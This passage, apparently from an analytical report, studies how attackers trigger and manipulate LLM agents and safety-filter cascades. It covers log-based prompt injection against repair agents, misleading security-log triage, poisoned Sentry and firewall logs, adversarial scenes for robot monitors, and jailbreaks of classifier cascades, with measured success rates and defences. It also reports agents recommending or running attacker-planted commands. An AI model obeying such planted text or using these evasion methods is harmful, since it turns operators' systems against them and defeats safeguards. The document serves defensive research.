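An attacker can often cause the failure, usually with less effort than it takes to fool a router or a confidence check, because they don't have to raise a score or guess a threshold. At the support desk, a customer can make the database lookup fail every time by typing an order number that doesn't exist, and the failed lookup triggers a call to the powerful model.

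The failure also leaves a record, which often contains whatever the attacker typed, because staff fixing an error need to see the input that caused it. The attacker therefore first causes an anomaly that brings in the powerful model, which then reads text or images the attacker put into the record. The best evidence comes from agents that repair computer systems, where the same web requests can both cause the anomaly and put the attacker's content into the record.

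### How a bad web request reaches a repair agent

Companies that run large websites collect telemetry: logs of individual events, measurements such as memory use, and traces that follow a request from one program to the next. Simple rules trigger an alert when something in the telemetry looks wrong. In newer systems, the alert starts an LLM agent that looks for the cause and proposes a repair or carries it out. The industry calls this kind of automation AIOps, short for AI for IT operations.

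In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked such agents. Their attacker can use only the public website and doesn't know which model the agent runs on or which parts of a request end up in the logs.

The attack tool, AIOpsDoom, first crawls the site and lists the addresses that accept input. A fuzzer, a program that sends malformed requests to provoke errors, then puts the attacker's text into every field it can safely change, including form fields, cookies and request headers. It also requests pages that don't exist. Many of these requests fail, and the site records the failures along with the input that caused them. In one run against a social network application, 120 requests left 29 telemetry records containing the attacker's text.

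The same requests can raise the alert. In the main experiments, the alert went off when the site returned more than 100 errors within 60 seconds, and a fast fuzzer can easily produce that many. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact threshold.

The planted text gives a false but plausible explanation for the errors that the attacker has just caused, and recommends a repair that fits this explanation. The repair might add a software source that the attacker controls, go back to a version with known security holes, or weaken a security setting. The text offers the agent an easy way to finish its task rather than telling it to abandon the task. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward hacking.

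In one example, an agent running on GPT-4o checked several measurements and reached the web server's logs at its fifth step. It then reported the attacker's false cause and recommended installing software from the attacker's source. The report included the server's exact version number, which the agent had looked up itself. An engineer reviewing the report might well trust it more because an outsider would not be expected to know that number.

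### How often the repair agents accepted the false cause

Pasquini and colleagues ran the attack five times on every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. It succeeded in 90% of the 180 runs.

| Runs included | Attack success |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking site | 82% |

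GPT-4.1 was more likely to notice that the planted entries looked broken and contained advice that didn't belong in a log. The hotel site was the hardest target because an attacker could only get text into its records of web addresses, which encode spaces and punctuation as strings of symbols. This garbled the text, and the agents often ignored it. The choice of repair made little difference. Downgrading software worked in 93% of runs, and the other two repairs each worked in 88%.

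A run counted as a success if the agent's final recommendation matched the attacker's repair. Another language model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 runs they checked by hand. A run could count as a success without anyone carrying out the repair, so where an engineer has to approve each repair, the attack also depends on the engineer approving the attacker's.

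The wording of the planted text mattered a great deal. The researchers replaced the tailored text with ten standard prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and delivered them the same way to the combination that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and in just over half the runs the agent identified the text as malicious. But prompt-injection detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed all the tailored texts, and a third detector caught 15%. The tailored texts read like ordinary engineering advice, which may be why they got through.

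An attacker does not need to set off an alert if the agent runs on a schedule. In a further test, the agent looked for problems without being prompted by an alert, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs (73%). With an alert, the attack had succeeded in 82% of runs against the same agent design and model, but the difference is too small to mean much with only 15 runs. Raising the alert threshold would therefore not protect a scheduled agent. Being able to set off the alert still helps an attacker, who can then choose when the agent runs and keep trying.

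### Removing the attacker's words

The same paper proposes a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes text written by outsiders from the telemetry before the agent reads it. It relies on most telemetry having a fixed format, which lets a program identify which parts of an entry came from the application and which came from a user.

Before the agent goes into service, the operator runs the attack tool's crawler and fuzzer against the site with a harmless marker word in place of the attacker's text. Outsiders can insert text wherever the marker appears in the telemetry. A language model then writes a pattern that matches each such entry and labels its parts. In use, AIOpsShield replaces each untrusted part with a neutral name, such as "User#12", and always gives the same input the same name. The agent can still see that one user caused 50 failed logins, but it can't read what that user typed.

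When Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded. The agents also remained about as useful. On 12 repair tasks with no attacker, each run three times, the agent succeeded 18 times without the defence and 17 times with it. The agent failed five of the tasks in every run, with or without the defence, so only the other seven could have shown a loss of usefulness.

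The defence used the same crawler and fuzzer as the attack, so it had already mapped the entry points that the attack would try. This makes its perfect score less conclusive. A real attacker might find an entry point that the operator's scan missed, although the operator can read the source code and should usually have the advantage. The patterns can also fail on telemetry with no regular structure, and the defence doesn't cover other sources that an agent reads.

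AIOpsShield also doesn't prevent the first step of the attack. It stops outsiders from controlling what the agent reads, but they can still trigger the agent by producing 100 errors in a minute, and the operator still pays for the investigation.

The support desk could clean its error reports this way, but not the customer's message, because the powerful model has to read the complaint to answer it. The software could instead label each piece of text with its source, as long as the labels come from outside the text. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a replay of past agent runs in which a single planted line made a simple check of where text came from miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it fixed the problem.

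### Injected text in security logs

Companies also use language models to sort security logs. Here, by contrast, an attacker may want the model to mark an intrusion as harmless so that nobody escalates it. Pandey and Bhujang tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (May 2026). For each condition, they generated 200 log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as password guessing or attempts to run commands on a server. They injected text into one field of each malicious entry, always a field that a real attacker could fill in.

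They compared four kinds of text added to malicious log entries. Direct orders to ignore previous instructions and text made to look encoded never got a malicious entry labeled benign, which also shows that the model could recognise the attacks when the added text had no effect. Text that falsely claimed to come from a security administrator got 68% of malicious entries labeled benign when the model was given a plain prompt. The fourth kind imitated the structure of the log, as if the entry had ended and a verdict followed. It worked best when the model had to write a summary, succeeding 96% of the time.

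Those summaries mostly left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that no action was needed. They rarely said outright that the event was benign, so a monitor that looked only for an explicit "benign" label would have missed nearly all of them.

The researchers then added three defences. The first marked each field as untrusted data. The other two did the same, but one also filtered suspicious phrases from the input and the other also forced the model's output into a fixed format. Averaged over all tasks and all four kinds of text, attack success fell from 26.6% with the plain prompt to 11.8% with the fixed format. But the average includes two kinds of text that hardly ever worked, which an attacker has no reason to use, so the table shows the most successful kind for each task.

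| Task | Plain prompt | Fields marked as data | Marked and filtered | Marked, fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the event | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise it | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| Average of these three | 68% | 43% | 26% | 30% |
| Average over all four kinds of text | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

The defences still more than halve the success rate of an attacker who picks the best text for each task, but about three attacks in ten get through the fixed format. Filtering does slightly better than the fixed format against this attacker and slightly worse on the overall average. Each condition had 120 malicious entries, so differences of less than about 7 to 9 points could be due to chance.

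These figures are a weak guide to current systems because they come from one small, old model and artificial logs. Success rates also change as models change. A simulation that Pandey and Bhujang based on earlier research predicted that direct orders would suppress 92% of malicious entries under the plain prompt, but the actual figure was zero. The model had no tools and the study had no escalation step, so it doesn't measure how often a false label would keep a case from a more powerful model. In a system that escalates only events marked suspicious or malicious, however, each of those benign labels would keep an event from the more powerful model.

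### Newer models and working products

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, including some much newer than those in the two studies above. Each model acted as an agent that investigates faults in a cloud system and can run commands to fix them. Shah planted 32 harmful texts, most of them disguised as official repair instructions, in realistic logs and error reports, and tested each text five times per model. The test software intercepted the commands so that none took effect.

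The agent's first dangerous command was exactly the planted one in 86.2% of runs with Llama 3.3 70B, 53.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 52.5% with GPT-4o, 8.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The planted text may still have influenced Sonnet, which ran other dangerous commands in 31 of its 160 runs but in none of 50 runs on harmless logs.

An attacker who can cause the failure at will can also repeat the attack. If each attempt had an independent 8.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is about 60%. The real figure could be lower, because a text that fails once may keep failing against the same model.

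Telling the agents to investigate but not make repairs reduced the rate to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran the planted command in 30% of runs. Input filters helped very little. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts outside the log format.

Shah placed the texts directly in the logs and then asked the agent to investigate, so this experiment tests only the second step of the attack. The first step would often be easy, since any user whose input causes an error may get that input into the application's logs.

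Software testing has a similar weakness. Mikhalev (2026), in *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, studied agents that sort failures reported by Cypress, a tool for testing websites. When a test failed, its error message included a customer's note from the page, and that message went into the agent's prompt. Of the three open models tested, one acted on the note in 156 of 165 runs, although the restrictions around the agent held.

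Researchers at Tenet Security have reported attacks on working products. In the first, which they call Agentjacking, the attacker sends a fake error report to Sentry, a service that collects reports of software crashes. The attacker doesn't need to break in, because websites that use Sentry publish the key needed to send it reports. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix open errors, the agent reads the fake report and runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions. According to The Hacker News (2026), Tenet ran controlled tests of the attack on more than 100 organisations and succeeded 85% of the time. Sentry blocked one specific text but declined to fix the underlying problem, which it considers technically impossible to defend against.

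Tenet presented a second version, Ghostjacking, at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. As SC Media describes it, the attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's firewall will block, with instructions hidden in the part that normally identifies the browser. The firewall blocks the request but records the instructions in its log. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the instructions as if they were a genuine finding. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, the agent can then redirect the company's web address to the attacker and report the problem as solved.

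These reports show that the route exists in products people use, but Tenet's success rate deserves some caution because the company benefits when the threat looks serious. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes it as a startup that protects organisations from rogue agents. In both attacks, a person has to call the agent. If a company let each new error or firewall alert call the agent automatically, an attacker could trigger the call without waiting for a person.

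Some designs deliberately call the agent when an attacker appears. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) set up a fake storage area that no ordinary user has a reason to open. Any contact with it starts an investigation by a language-model agent. The benign escalation rate r is close to zero, so nearly everything the agent sees is hostile. But an intruder chooses the names of the files they request or upload, and the cloud provider records those names word for word. Manivannan and Alharthi point out that an intruder who suspects a decoy can use the file names to write to the agent. They specify a defence that would separate the intruder's text from the provider's own data, but say that their prototype doesn't include it. The prototype's ten test scenarios covered actions such as listing, downloading and deleting files.

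### Asking a stronger model for advice

In the advisor pattern, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, a cheap model does the work and consults a powerful one when it gets stuck or needs a plan. The powerful model never takes over. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the cheap model can request advice but can't add a question or a summary. Anthropic's server then sends the powerful model the whole conversation so far, including the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions and every tool result. The powerful model has no tools of its own. It writes a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long, and the cheap model receives only that text.

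This limits the attack. If the support desk used the pattern, hostile text that reached the powerful model could not make that model issue a refund directly. The powerful model also receives the tool results directly, so a misleading summary from the cheap model can't hide the original evidence.

Seeing the full conversation also exposes the powerful model to injections. If any web page, log or customer message that the cheap model has read contains one, the powerful model reads it too. Its advice then goes to the cheap model, which, unlike the powerful one, has tools and has just asked for guidance. A harmful repair could pass through both models, and the cheap one might be more likely to follow it because it comes from the advisor. The cheap model would also need the refund tool, so the operator could no longer reserve the authority to issue refunds for the powerful one.

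An attacker may also be able to control whether the powerful model is called. The cheap model triggers the call, so an attacker could make its task fail repeatedly or plant text that tells it to call the powerful model. These calls can be expensive. In an example in Anthropic's documentation, one call accounted for about three quarters of the tokens that the two models generated. An operator can cap calls within a single request, but there is no cap by default, and limiting them across a whole conversation requires the operator's own code.

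An attacker could try to suppress the consultation by making it fail. If the conversation is too long for the powerful model or the operator has reached its rate limit, the cheap model gets an error and continues without advice. Direct calls to the powerful model count toward the same rate limit, so an attacker who forces many consultations could use up capacity that other parts of the operator's system need.

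Anthropic's early benchmarks for this pattern measure quality and cost, not resistance to attack. The closest evidence comes from the attacks on the repair agents, which Pasquini and colleagues counted as successful if the agent merely recommended the harmful repair. An advisor without tools can make the same mistake. Their success rates of 84% to 96% are not estimates for this pattern, because they tested older models and used a single agent, with no second model that might have rejected the advice.

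### Robots and vehicles

A robot can call a powerful model when it sees something strange, but it can't stop the world while the model thinks. AESOP, which Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues described in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), handles this with a fast detector and a slow reasoner. The detector turns what the robot observes into an embedding and compares it with stored embeddings of normal scenes. In a simple form, the score is

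s(x) = 1 − the highest similarity between x and any stored scene.

The operator sets the threshold from normal scenes, much as with a router. If the score crosses it, a large language model considers what is wrong and chooses among fallback plans the designers prepared, such as landing a drone at a safe site. It can also decide that the scene is harmless and let the robot continue. Until it answers, the robot's planner allows only movements that keep all the fallback plans possible.

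In those tests, the fast detector recognised anomalies more accurately than GPT models that reasoned about the scene in words, even when its embeddings came from a fairly small language model.

FORTRESS, from Ganai, Sinha and colleagues' *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), does its slow reasoning before a problem arises. While the robot is operating normally, models that process text and images occasionally identify possible failures and where the robot could safely go. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system quickly plans a route to one of those places, avoiding areas that look dangerous. Designers don't have to write fixed fallback plans. FORTRESS judged safety more accurately than slow reasoning models prompted only when the problem arose, on artificial test cases and on data from a walking robot. It also made planning more successful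 in simulations and on a real drone.

With AESOP, someone who creates a strange scene can trigger a call to the language model and control part of its input. Unlike the repair agents, the model can only select a prepared plan, so the attacker can't make it invent a new action. They might still be able to make a drone land or a vehicle pull over whenever they liked. With FORTRESS, the models choose safe places before the alarm, so triggering it can't influence that reasoning. An attacker would need to put something misleading in view while the models were choosing.

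The tests of both systems used hazards and unusual scenes, but none that an attacker had designed to deceive the monitor. An attacker's scene can differ little from an accidental one. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study by several of the AESOP researchers, simulated a car passing a billboard picturing a stop sign. This can happen by accident, but anyone able to put up a poster could also do it deliberately.

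Text in the scene may also reach the model. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues placed signs with written commands in view of a robot's camera. The signs misled models that processed both images and text in driving and drone tasks. Those models were already making decisions, so the signs didn't have to set off an anomaly detector first. In a system like AESOP, an unusual sign could both set off the detector and mislead the model that is then called.

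### Deliberately fooling an anomaly detector

Under AESOP's score, forcing an alarm seems easier than preventing one. An attacker can force an alarm with a scene unlike every stored example, and an absurd object in the road might be enough. Preventing one requires making a dangerous scene resemble a stored scene while keeping the danger, although a close match to a single stored scene is enough. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.2 and a dangerous scene's highest similarity to any stored normal scene is 0.7, for a score of 0.3. Raising its similarity to one stored scene to 0.85 would lower the score to 0.15 and stop the alarm.

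In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020), Jiefeng Chen and colleagues studied detectors meant to recognise images unlike an image classifier's training data. Very small changes to the pixels made normal images look abnormal, which corresponds to forcing escalation, and abnormal images look normal, which corresponds to suppressing it. Training on such altered images made the detectors considerably more robust. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner had already defeated ten methods for spotting deliberately altered images by designing attacks that took the detector into account.

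Those attackers could edit the digital image, and the strongest of them knew how the detector worked. Changing a real scene is harder, because the change has to work from different distances and angles and in different lighting. If a system first describes the scene in words, as some language-model monitors do, the attacker also has to change the description. These obstacles matter much less to someone who wants to force an alarm, since they can use an object that really is strange. Even a perfect detector would raise the alarm, just as the support desk's database would still find no match for an invented order number.

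## Do safety filters that escalate only suspicious conversations hold up?

Safety filters that escalate only suspicious conversations have held up well against human attackers and cost very little to run, but automated attacks got past them in 2026. They are still the strongest case for calling a powerful model only on unusual inputs, because their designers expected hostile traffic from the start and paid people to attack the filters.

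These filters protect an AI model that answers users' questions from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards and obtain dangerous help. Universal jailbreaks are the most useful to attackers because they work on most of the dangerous questions in a field. To stop jailbreaks, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange between user and model, and a stronger classifier checks only the suspicious ones. The stronger classifier plays the role of the powerful model in this report, although it may be less capable than the model it protects.

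### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked prompts and answers separately. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about what the model may help with. According to Anthropic, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to computing costs. Attackers also found ways to make the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own.

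*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic fixed both problems. Anthropic first switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This was harder to fool but used 50% more compute, so Anthropic put another classifier in front of it. In the first version of this cascade, the first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second. It escalated about 10% of traffic, but because it had to read everything, it accounted for about 77% of the total compute.

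The final version replaces the small model with a probe, a simple formula that reads the protected model's activations. These are the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text, so the probe gets them for free. For each token, it calculates

z(probe) = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and w and b are weights learned from examples. The system averages this score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. For a typical open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

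If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the second stage, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this job. It then combines the two scores,

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier),

and refuses if the result is too high. Suppose it refuses above 0 and the probe gives a score of 2. The exchange can continue only if the classifier's score is below about −2.4. An attacker who has set off the probe therefore needs the second classifier to be confident that the exchange is harmless.

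Combining the scores helps because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes. On exchanges from earlier attack tests, the second classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with the small language model's. The probe therefore avoids some of the shared failures that limit other cascades.

### Cost and refusals

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the filter for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anyone. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, but the whole system would have refused only 0.05%, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users.

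The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Compute is relative to the first design, and the last two columns come from tests with paid attackers.

| System | Compute | Share of real traffic refused | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
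| Cascade starting with a small model | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and 8 times less than the earlier cascade. Selective escalation explains only part of the 40-fold reduction, because switching to the newer second-stage classifier alone cut compute use by a factor of three. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

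Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% it published for its original classifiers. The improvement is much smaller against the version of those classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built for their own comparison, which refused 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the cascade it replaced. These rates cover all traffic, including any real attacks, so some refusals may have been correct.

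### What paid attackers found

Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a technique that could get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A technique counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one such technique, which took 30 hours to develop, and none that worked on all eight questions.

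That is the lowest rate of the four systems, but one discovery is too little evidence to tell which system is strongest. If the final system were only as robust as the earlier cascade, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. Assuming the attempts are independent, testers would then find one or none about half the time. Even at the original design's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The tests therefore give no sign that the huge cost saving weakened the filter, but they don't establish that the final system is more robust.

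The tests also differed in which Claude models the systems protected, and for the two cascades Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards. A good result in a bounty programme doesn't rule out better attacks. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

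### What an attacker gains by forcing a check

An attacker who forces a safety filter to escalate only subjects their own conversation to a stricter check, whereas forced escalation at the support desk gives them access to a model that can issue refunds. The filter's second classifier returns a score and has no tools, so hostile text can at most make it return a wrong score.

An attacker who only wants to force escalation can add delay and a little computation. If the filter adds about 1% to total computation when 5.5% of traffic escalates, and the second stage accounts for nearly all of that increase, checking an exchange takes roughly 18% as much computation as answering it. Forcing the check therefore raises the exchange's computation to about 1.2 times the usual amount, compared with 10.5 times in the earlier example of a question-answering cascade.

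Two attacks may be exceptions. Someone could plant suspicious text in a document so that the filter refuses another person's harmless request. An attacker might also overload the second stage, which would be dangerous if the system then let exchanges through unchecked. Cunningham and colleagues report neither attack, but they found that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks.

### What the first stage misses

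Suppressed escalation is the bigger problem. If an attack keeps the probe's score below the threshold, the second classifier never sees it. The share of attacks that the cascade catches is

share the first stage flags × share of those that the second stage catches.

If the first stage flags 80% of attacks, the cascade can catch at most 80%, even with a perfect second stage. If the first stage flags 99% and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 94%. Later stages never see a harmful request that the first stage misses, so they can't correct the mistake, though the protected model may still refuse the request.

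This is a reason to set the first threshold low. For their earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data, and accepted the resulting 10% escalation rate. With a probe as the first stage, doubling the escalation rate from 5.5% to 11% would raise the filter's compute from only about 1% to 2% of the model's own. However, a threshold based on known attacks may be too high to catch new ones.

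*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design from Google DeepMind for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe clears prompts that score below one threshold, flags those that score above a second, higher threshold, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to an LLM. A harmless prompt with a very high score therefore gets no second check, unlike in Anthropic's system.

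Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Such a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The table gives some of the error rates for the probe and Flash used separately.

| Type of prompt | Error measured | Probe alone | Flash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
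| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short, direct attacks | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by another model | Misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe was better on known jailbreaks but missed twice as many of the disguised attacks. Its threshold in this test was set as if a false alarm on ordinary traffic were ten times as bad as a miss. A cascade can use a lower threshold for escalation, so it should let fewer attacks through unseen. But Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They also tested only prompts, so their results don't show how well the design would detect harm in the model's answers.

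A more accurate probe would miss fewer harmful conversations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Reflection AI that keeps a running memory of the conversation. When set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for an LLM that read the text. Operators usually add an LLM as a second stage because they expect it to be more accurate than the probe, so this result suggests that a second stage won't always help.

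Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on their company's model and estimated that the probe would cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But recorded attacks can't change in response to a new defence, so live attackers would probably succeed more often.

### Automated attacks in 2026

In December 2025, UKTN (2025) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had found a way past every system it tested, but that the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours.

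Two months later, UK AISI announced a fully automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it believes was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attacker needs to see only whether the system blocks each input, so hiding the filter's scores doesn't prevent the attack.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the method on 25 harmful biology prompts. On three Claude models, 92% to 100% of the attacks got past the exchange classifier Anthropic was using at the time, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability. Earlier jailbreaks often reduced answer quality much more. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that lowered Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Defenders can no longer expect an attacker who gets past the filter to receive poor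 answers.

The 2026 results are for the exchange classifier, so they don't show how often the probe flagged these attacks or whether adding its score would have led to more refusals. But they show that surviving 1,700 hours of human attacks is weak evidence of how a filter will perform against an automated search.

Anthropic has since used the same two-stage design against cyberattacks. UK AISI tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June 2026. SC Media reported that AISI found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours and extended it to multi-step attacks with tools after about two days, but didn't complete any long attack. AISI cautioned that these times don't measure how robust the safeguards are compared with others.

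Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke the model too. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the US government then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew it from public use. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, with Anthropic calling it potentially narrow. The model later became available again.

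Fable 5's filter also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger than for earlier models, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. A wider margin misses fewer harmful requests but gives users more refusals, whereas lowering the first-stage threshold mainly uses more compute. For Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic kept a wide margin but reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

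More recent tests by outside contractors were encouraging but short. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, one company spent about 100 hours attacking the cyber safeguards and completed only one task, using a technique that probably wouldn't work on other tasks. A second company spent 16 hours without success, and a third company's automated attacker failed every task with 150 attempts at each. Anthropic still doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. The one serious vulnerability in the final Constitutional Classifiers++ test took a participant 30 hours to develop, so 16 hours without success is little reassurance about an attacker with more time.

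## Is it worse for a hostile input to reach the powerful model or to be kept from it?

It is worse for a hostile input to reach the powerful model if that model can do things the cheap one can't, such as issue refunds. If both models have the same tools, it is usually worse for the input to stay with the cheap one, because stronger models have tended to resist manipulation better. There are exceptions, and most of the recent evidence for this tendency comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

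### Two opposite worries

Unlike the shop, which sends unusual messages to its powerful model, Anthropic sends some of the most suspicious ones to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that people could cause serious damage by misusing Fable 5's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 therefore answers queries on some topics, which happens in less than 5% of sessions on average.

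According to Data Science Dojo's summary of Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 found and exploited software flaws in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Someone who gets a harmful answer from the stronger model therefore gets a much more useful answer than the weaker model would give.

The opposite worry is that attackers succeed more often against the weaker model. When Zhang and colleagues sent 250 harmful prompts to each of their two models, the weaker model, Mixtral, gave harmful answers to 76% of them, and the powerful model, GPT-4o, to 10.4%. Sun and colleagues' altered headlines also hurt the weaker model far more than the powerful one. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) makes this case against Anthropic's arrangement, in which a classifier picks out the riskiest-looking requests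 and hands them to a model with weaker defences against prompt injection.

These worries concern different attackers. One is the model's own user, who wants help breaking into a computer, and the damage depends on how good the help is. The other is an outsider who plants a prompt injection to turn another person's agent against them, and the damage depends mostly on what that agent has permission to do. Opus 4.8 writes worse exploits than Fable 5, but it is just as capable of forwarding a private email in response to an injection.

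### Does a stronger model resist better?

Anthropic's figures from May 2026 suggest that more powerful models resist prompt injection better. VentureBeat reported that, with safeguards off, prompt injections hijacked a browser agent in 50.7% of attempts when it ran on Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.9% on Mythos Preview, a model not yet on sale. Anthropic later found that Opus 5's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 as an agent were in resisting prompt injection.

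More detailed results followed in September. The security company Gray Swan tested models on 1,804 attacks from public competitions like those Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. The most resistant model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Flash is Google's cheaper line, so strength alone doesn't explain the ranking across companies.

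A model that resists known attacks can still fail against new ones. Gray Swan therefore also used an automated attacker that had practised on the test scenarios, and Anthropic ran a browser test with attacks from professional testers. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when prompt injection filters were off and the models reasoned before acting.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
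|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, strongest attacker | 56.9% | 86.9% | 90.9% | 19.5% |
| Using a computer's screen | 0.07% | 2.5% | 0.18% | 2.25% |
| Browser | 2.6% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

Sonnet 5, the least capable of the four, did best in two of the three tests. Part of the reason is that Fable 5.1 did not answer many of the requests sent to it. In the coding test, the safety classifier passed about 64% of them to Opus 4.8. The attacker succeeded on nearly nine in ten of those and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the browser test, 16% of attempts fell back to an older model, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The success rate was about 12% after a fallback and 0.9% without one.

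The comparison is less clear than it looks, because the classifier selected which requests to pass on. It flags text that resembles a cyberattack, and the most effective injections may resemble one too, so Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of the same requests. The older models were also at a disadvantage, because Gray Swan trained its attacker against earlier Claude models and the browser attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7, the immediate predecessor of Opus 4.8.

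On the fixed set of known attacks, the fallback made no difference. One of the 1,653 attacks answered by an older model succeeded, compared with four of the 5,471 answered by Fable 5.1. The fallback can't explain all of the coding results, because Anthropic reports that some attacks succeeded directly against Fable 5 and Opus 5.

Anthropic's tests of malicious users show a smaller effect in the same direction. Fable 5.1 behaved slightly worse with its fallbacks than alone, because the older fallback models answered some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused. Those answers may not have been as useful to a wrongdoer as answers from Fable 5.1 would have been.

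There is little independent evidence on current models. In Shah's tests of agents that read cloud logs, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to run the exact command an attacker had planted. Together with Sonnet 5's results, this suggests that a model's training matters at least as much as its general ability in resisting such attacks. An operator choosing models for a cascade can't assume that the more expensive one will resist attacks better.

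### When a better model is easier to fool

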